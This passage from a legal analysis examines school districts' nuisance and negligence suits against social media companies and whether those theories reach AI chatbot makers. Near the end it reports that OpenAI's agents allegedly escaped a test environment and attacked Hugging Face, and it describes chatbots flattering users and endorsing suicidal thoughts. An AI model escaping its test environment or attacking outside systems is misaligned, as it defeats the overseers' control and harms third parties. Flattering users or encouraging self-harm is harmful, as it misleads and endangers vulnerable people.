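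The districts also had to show interference with a public right, and a large number of private injuries is not enough. Under the Restatement (Second), polluting a stream is not a public nuisance if it only deprives fifty landowners of water for their own land, but it is one if it kills the fish in a navigable stream, because everyone loses the right to fish. The companies argued that social media harms particular children, as lead paint does. Gonzalez Rogers answered that any interference with a public right can be described as a series of individual harms, and that the companies offer their apps to everyone.

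The judge's answer makes it hard to say what would *not* be a public nuisance if it made enough people ill. The districts might do better to rely on the right to education, because students share a classroom and a few compulsive users can disrupt it for the rest. The judge did not rule on that right because she had already accepted the right to public health.

Finally, a private plaintiff seeking damages for a public nuisance needs a "special injury," one different in kind from the public's. Courts in Maine and Arkansas had rejected hospitals' opioid claims because other institutions, such as ambulance services, bore similar costs. Under that approach, the districts would probably lose, since clinics and the police also deal with troubled teenagers. Gonzalez Rogers compared the districts with the whole public, as the Restatement does. Having to divert staff and money is a different kind of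 harm from the illness the public suffers. Because the districts had shown a special injury, they could also ask for abatement.

Of the six districts with test cases, Irvington in New Jersey and Charleston County in South Carolina lost their nuisance claims and have to rely on negligence. Tucson, whose trial is next, kept its nuisance claims because both sides agreed to treat Arizona as following the Restatement (Second).

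### Judge Kuhl's answer

Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court had reached the opposite result on June 7, 2024, in *Opinion and Order re (1) Defendants' Demurrer to Certain School District Complaints* (2024). She dismissed every claim by four school districts and gave them no chance to amend their complaints. The districts were San Diego, Brevard County in Florida, West Warwick in Rhode Island, and Vancouver in Washington State.

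On negligence, Kuhl relied on the economic loss rule and a California Supreme Court decision about a gas leak. The leak had driven residents from their homes, and the court denied compensation to local businesses that lost customers because it saw no clear way to limit who could recover. Kuhl thought the schools' claims had the same problem. If a public school could recover, she reasoned, so might private schools, colleges, employers whose staff were addicted as children, and public health services. She quoted Benjamin Cardozo's 1931 warning about "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class."

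Gonzalez Rogers cited the same warning four months later but wrote that the problem had not been argued and did not appear to apply to the California claims. Kuhl's ruling is more persuasive on California negligence law because she worked through the state supreme court's reasoning and explained who else could sue. Meta's alleged targeting of schools plausibly distinguishes districts from the other potential plaintiffs she listed, since Meta did not study employers the way it studied high schools, but Kuhl gave those allegations little weight.

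Brevard County had also sought compensation for physical damage, including an elementary school sink that a student had apparently torn from the wall by jumping on it. Kuhl held that the companies could not have foreseen that a student's emotional harm would lead to vandalism. She compared the claim to making a restaurant pay for a car crash caused by a diner who got sick from its spoiled food. Section 230 barred the claim that TikTok's challenge videos had encouraged the damage.

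Kuhl rejected the nuisance claims under all four states' laws. In her view, the right not to be harmed by an app belongs to each child who uses it, and it doesn't become a public right because many children are harmed. California's appeals courts had already refused to let plaintiffs use nuisance claims to recover damages for harmful products. One court feared that such claims would turn nuisance into "a monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort." Kuhl added that under Florida law, a school district can't share in the public's injury because an entity can't become addicted. Gonzalez Rogers later rejected a similar argument because it would leave almost no private plaintiff able to sue. Under that argument, an addicted child couldn't sue because the child's injury is the same in kind as the public's, and a school couldn't sue because it can't suffer an injury to its health.

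The judges were partly following different precedents. Kuhl had to follow California's appeals courts, while Gonzalez Rogers gave more weight to a 2003 Ninth Circuit decision that allowed a nuisance suit against gunmakers under California law. As a result, a California district can pursue a nuisance claim in Oakland that it would probably lose in Los Angeles.

After Kuhl's ruling, the districts' lawyers said they were "evaluating all appellate options" (Insurance Journal, 2024). They said the decision affected only a limited number of districts and that they would keep pursuing the other districts' claims in her court.

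### What Breathitt lost and what it received

Breathitt County's case was the first to quantify a district's loss. The district reportedly claimed $62,330 for outside vendors, $2,183 for property damage, and between $2.2 million and $3.0 million for staff time. That would make staff time about 97% of its past losses. The district reportedly estimated that time from a survey of teachers and affidavits, not from records kept as the work was done.

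The companies argued that Kentucky law does not compensate for "lost time" and that the method behind the estimate was unsound. The first objection raises a real difficulty because a teacher who spends an hour confiscating phones earns the same salary as one who spends it teaching, so the district's payroll doesn't rise. But the district has paid for an hour of teaching that its students did not get. The survey is easier to attack because teachers can't readily recall how many hours they lost to social media, let alone how many they lost because a parental control was missing. Gonzalez Rogers denied the companies summary judgment, so a jury would have had to decide how much weight to give the estimate.

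The companies also argued that Breathitt had sued too late. Kentucky allows one year for negligence claims and five for public nuisance. The district sued in 2023, but it had installed a filter to block social media in 2016, and its superintendent testified that from 2017 he spent about 20% of his working time on social media concerns. The judge held that the deadline did not start to run until the district could have discovered that the apps' design was to blame, and that dealing with students' posts would not have revealed this. The ruling let the claim proceed, but it could have hurt Breathitt at trial, because the district can't recover for harm from content. If the superintendent's hours in 2017 were spent on content, the companies could argue that the hours teachers reported later were too.

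Breathitt also wanted the companies to pay for a mental health plan, reportedly lasting 15 years. The companies objected that the plan mostly treated students, so it addressed their injuries and not the district's. They also said that abatement was unavailable because money would be an adequate remedy. Abatement is an equitable remedy, which courts traditionally reserve for harm that damages can't repair. A jury can award the price of such a plan as compensation for future costs, and the judge reportedly allowed Breathitt to seek it on that basis, but not as abatement. An injunction reportedly remained possible, which makes sense because a payment to Breathitt would not change how the apps work.

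A district that seeks future damages has to prove its own probable costs, while a court ordering abatement can consider what it would take to end the nuisance.

The $27 million settlement in May 2026 was roughly nine to twelve times the past losses that Breathitt reportedly claimed. The district's lawyer said it would decide through its budget process how to use the money, including for student mental health, according to SamSearch's *Kentucky School District Settles Lawsuit with Social Media Giants for $27 Million*. The amount may reflect the cost of the future plan, or what four companies would pay to avoid an unfavorable first verdict that 1,200 other districts could use in negotiations, so it does not show that a jury would have accepted the district's estimates. At $27 million each, those districts would receive more than $32 billion, far more than the $3 billion that YouTube was reportedly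 considering for its share. The settlement also does not show which company's conduct mattered most, or whether the negligence claim was stronger than the nuisance claim.

### New Mexico's nuisance judgment

A court has found that Meta created a public nuisance, but in a case brought by a state. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports that a jury first awarded New Mexico's attorney general $375 million in civil penalties, the maximum $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury in May 2026, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

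On August 6 the New Mexico judge ruled that Meta's platforms had created a nuisance by adding to a mental health crisis among young people and making the sexual exploitation of children easier (Hendrix (2026), *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). He compared the psychological harm to children to pollution (Education Week (2026)). He wrote that Meta was "not alone" in causing the problem but had contributed substantially to it (Gizmodo, *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*).

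The comparison with pollution makes the claim resemble a traditional public nuisance claim, but it doesn't fully answer Kuhl's objection, because people can't avoid breathing dirty air, while a child has to open Instagram to be harmed by it. The comparison fits better where one student's use affects others, as in a classroom.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, about 15% of the $3.7 billion that the state had requested (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). Of that $567 million, $420 million is for treatment. He also ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restrict AI chatbots, and show warnings. These measures apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline (PBS, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Meta said it would appeal, and Attorney General Raúl Torrez told Good Morning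 America that he expected the process to take months or years.

This result does not automatically extend to school districts. New Mexico sued on behalf of the public, so it did not have to show a special injury or prove what any one school had spent. The state generally could not have recovered damages for a statutory nuisance, according to IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*, an article from an association of privacy professionals. The fund will instead pay for a five-year program run by the state. Kuhl made the same distinction in 2024. She noted that a California appeals court had let a county sue over lead paint on behalf of the people to have the hazard removed, but had refused to let property owners use nuisance law to recover damages for themselves. Her reasoning would therefore not rule out a suit like New Mexico's, even though it defeated San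 Diego's.

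## Do these rulings apply to generative AI products?

A school district that sued a chatbot company would probably have less trouble with Section 230 than the districts suing Meta have had, because the company's own model generates the text students read. The district would face a harder question about free speech, and at least as much difficulty showing that harm to its students is also a loss to the district itself. No school district appears to have brought such a suit. Florida and California have both made public nuisance claims against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but neither state is suing over school budgets.

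### Who provides a chatbot's words?

Section 230 protects an online service only for information "provided by another information content provider." On Instagram, that other provider is whoever made the post, but a chatbot's reply has no such author. Under the statute, anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information is also its provider, which seems to include a company that trains and runs a model. Brown's *DOES SECTION 230 PROTECT AI* reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a member of Congress, agrees that it would not protect the company.

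As of October 2025, no court had decided whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content, Fortune (2025) reported. The closest ruling since then is *Bouck v. Meta*, which a federal court in northern California decided on March 24, 2026. Victims of a Chinese penny stock scam advertised on Facebook and Instagram alleged that Meta's generative AI tools had enhanced the scammers' ads. The court held that Meta could lose its Section 230 protection because of this help. It reached that conclusion "relatively easily," according to Tushnet (2026) in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*.

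*Bouck* should help people who sue over chatbots, because Meta's tools only improved ads that scammers had supplied, whereas a chatbot composes the whole reply. But the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and its decision binds no other court, as the law firm Katten notes in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). By July, two lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson wrote that courts were becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 in generative AI cases, at least at that early stage, according to the firm's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

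The law firm Crowell & Moring, by contrast, argues that Section 230 does extend to generative AI. It relies partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for recommending ISIS content and described the algorithm as "agnostic" about what it carried. The comparison is weak because *Taamneh* concerned aiding terrorism, not Section 230, and Twitter's algorithm passed along posts that users had written.

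The companies could argue more plausibly that users write part of the conversation. Goldman has suggested that the law might come to treat a model and the person prompting it as "some kind of co-creators," Reason reported. Jess Miers, another law professor, told the magazine that liability is hard to justify when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. That is a good point about fault, but it doesn't support the Section 230 defense, because a company partly responsible for the text is still one of its providers.

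If Section 230 does not apply, a plaintiff has much less need for Judge Gonzalez Rogers's feature-by-feature method. A district could object to what a chatbot writes and how it keeps a student talking, as well as to missing timers and weak age checks.

### Free speech

The argument that a chatbot's replies are the company's own words defeats a Section 230 defense but creates a First Amendment problem for plaintiffs. The replies then resemble the notifications that social media companies write themselves, and Gonzalez Rogers held that the First Amendment protects the timing of those notifications.

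The first court to consider this question left it open. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had allegedly become addicted to Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters, and fallen in love with one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In a motion that George Mason University (2026) quotes, the company compared the suit to earlier ones over music, films and video games that courts had dismissed. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in central Florida let most of the case proceed. She wrote that "at this stage" she was "not prepared" to hold that the model's output was speech.

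Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called any suggestion that the output isn't speech "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong," because speech means stringing words together. He also noted that the company relied on its users' right to receive speech, so it didn't have to say who was publishing the text. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticized the ruling, and the free speech group FIRE called Conway's analysis in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* "cursory."

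The critics are probably right that the output is speech, but that wouldn't defeat every claim. Courts allow suits over some kinds of speech, such as fraud and defamation, and a claim about missing age checks doesn't depend on anything the chatbot wrote. Goldman thinks the First Amendment also bars mandatory age checks. He points as well to *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a federal court in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users, partly because expression made to be engaging is still protected. Gonzalez Rogers disagrees with him on age checks, and no higher court has decided the question for chatbots. Character.AI has since settled, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), so an appeal in *Garcia* is unlikely.

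The next ruling may come in a suit by the widow of one of the victims of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

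### Is a chatbot a product?

Conway also held that Character.AI is a product to the extent that the claims concern defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. Goldman observed that the social media rulings make a similar distinction. He thinks the distinction makes no sense in either setting, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

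His objection is stronger for chatbots. A court can consider Instagram's missing timer without reading any posts, but the alleged defect in a chatbot is often the way it talks. Florida, for example, alleges that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as having human emotions in order to win users' trust. Although a single affectionate sentence looks like expression, a tendency to flatter that appears across millions of conversations, and that the company can adjust through training, looks more like design. OpenAI said in April 2025 that its GPT-4o model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous," according to PPC Land (2026).

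The law firm Quinn Emanuel, writing about generative AI, cites Gonzalez Rogers's 2023 order in the Oakland litigation as an example of a court allowing claims about design. In California state court in Los Angeles, Judge Kuhl instead held in October 2023 that social media platforms are not products but that the plaintiffs could sue for negligence. Another California court will probably have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court grouped twelve suits against OpenAI into a single proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

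School districts could avoid this dispute, as they have in the social media cases. But they would still have to prove fault and causation, and a chatbot company can win on those grounds without special immunity. In May 2025, a Georgia judge granted OpenAI summary judgment in radio host Mark Walters's defamation suit over false text from ChatGPT (Thyagarajan, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*).

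### Florida's and California's nuisance claims

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The last of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's Office complaint is public nuisance. The state alleges that ChatGPT has harmed public health by encouraging self-harm, violence, eating disorders and addiction, and asks for an injunction and money to abate the nuisance.

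This claim closely resembles the school districts' theory, but Florida, like New Mexico, is suing on the public's behalf, so it doesn't need to show a special injury. The state could still lose if the Florida court takes Kuhl's view of Brevard County's claim, that the right at stake belongs to each user and not to the public.

California's suit of November 16, 2026 is quite different, and the state objects in it to how OpenAI tests its models. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, relies on two state laws, one against unfair competition and one on abating public nuisances. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control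 of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

California's theory avoids several of the school districts' problems. OpenAI can change its own tests, so a court order could end the alleged nuisance. Section 230 has little to do with a break-in, and the state isn't seeking treatment costs. But much of the alleged danger lies in future attacks, and the court will have to decide how much risk amounts to a nuisance. A win for California would show that nuisance law can apply to an AI developer, but not that a school can recover for its students' use of a chatbot.

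Other governments have relied mainly on consumer protection law. Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mostly over allegedly false claims of safety and the collection of children's data (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes an earlier suit that other states could copy under their own consumer and privacy laws. Suing for deception is safer than suing for public nuisance because the state doesn't have to identify a public right.

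### A hypothetical suit over counselors' time

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a school district employs ten counselors, who each cost $90,000 a year. They spend 4% of their time on students who have become attached to one company's companion chatbot, so the district sues the company for $36,000 a year, claiming negligence and public nuisance. The district's state follows the Restatement (Second) of Torts.

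The district could begin its duty argument with *Garcia*, in which Conway found that releasing Character.AI to the public had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. But she was considering harm to a user, not to a school. Gonzalez Rogers recognized a duty to schools largely because the social media companies had allegedly targeted them. A company whose chatbot students use alone at home may have no internal documents about schools. Without evidence of targeting, the district would have little answer to Kuhl's concern that colleges, employers and clinics could sue too.

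A company that supplies chatbots to schools would be easier to connect to those schools. Parents from eight states have sued Google to remove its Gemini chatbot from classroom products, claiming that the company essentially forces students to use it (Mion, 2026, *Parents file lawsuit seeking to block Google's AI tools in school systems*). But a district that sued its chatbot supplier would probably have a contract with the company, so the economic loss rule could block its negligence claim. The company would also point out that the district had given students the chatbot.

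The public right is harder to establish than in the social media cases. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, which Florida cites, found that 72% of teenagers had used AI for companionship at least once. Gonzalez Rogers might accept such widespread use as a threat to public health, but the conversations are private, and Kuhl would probably see many individual injuries rather than an injury to the public. The district's argument that one student's use disrupts other students is also weaker, because it fits group chats and filmed challenges better than a student talking to a chatbot at night.

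Special injury would be no harder to show than before. The derivative injury objection is stronger here because the district claims only counselors' time, with no spending on phone pouches or anything else that is clearly the school's own.

The district gains most on causation. A student's chat history can show what the chatbot wrote and when, and it comes from a single company. A counselor might be able to link a crisis to a particular conversation, which is much harder with a feed that mixes thousands of people's posts. If Section 230 doesn't protect the output, the district also avoids much of the work of separating harm caused by features it can sue over from harm caused by features it can't.

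But a transcript can't show whether the student would have needed a counselor anyway. Florida cites an MIT Media Lab study in which people who used ChatGPT more each day over four weeks were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on AI. That could mean that chatbots make people lonely or that lonely people use them more. Another study in the complaint found that about 13% of teenage chatbot users had been exposed to suicidal messages, but that figure doesn't show how many later needed help at school.

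If the district is among the 1,200 suing Meta, it may also have weakened its case against the chatbot company, which will quote the district's earlier filings blaming social media for its counselors' workload. The rise in distress that Seattle reported ended in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. The district would have to show that chatbots added to the workload and make sure it wasn't seeking money from two industries for the same counselor hours.

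Logs that counselors keep of their hours as they work would be much better evidence of damages than Breathitt County's survey. The damages would still be small, and $36,000 would not pay for a trial unless many districts shared the expense. Abatement could be worth more, but a company can reduce the harm left to abate by changing its product. Character.AI barred children from its chatbots after Garcia sued, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026). After such a change, the district could ask for help for students already affected, but it would have less need for an injunction.

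Under Gonzalez Rogers's approach, the nuisance claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss, while the negligence claim would depend on evidence linking the company to schools. Both claims would probably fail under Kuhl's approach.

### Courts or legislatures?

The argument over using nuisance law against AI developers has so far been mostly between the parties. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, argues that OpenAI has imposed severe costs on the state and its communities. Both arguments follow the traditional case for nuisance law, which makes whoever creates a hazard pay to remove it, even if no legislature foresaw the hazard.

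OpenAI objects to being singled out. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California was suing one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). After the eight states sued in October, the company said it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*). The objection is fair as a point about consistency, since an injunction against OpenAI wouldn't bind its competitors. But a polluter can't escape a nuisance suit by showing that its neighbors pollute too, so the objection is a poor defense to liability.

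Goldman worries about the volume of litigation, and wrote after *Garcia* that plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry." He was discussing private suits, but a broad nuisance doctrine would add thousands of public bodies as possible plaintiffs. The Restatement (Third)'s preference for legislation points to a more general argument for leaving the matter to lawmakers. They can set one standard in advance, whereas a judge rules on one defendant after the harm has happened.

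Minnesota has shown that a legislature can act quickly on a narrow problem. In May 2026 it banned AI "nudification," the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people, with 197 lawmakers in favor and one against. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in July, five days before it took effect. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that a judge refused to suspend the law, partly because xAI had waited so long. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is much harder to define in a statute than a fake nude image. Congress could also stop states from regulating AI. Congressional Republicans proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, which 36 attorneys general opposed, and Goldman was unsure whether it would stop suits like Garcia's.
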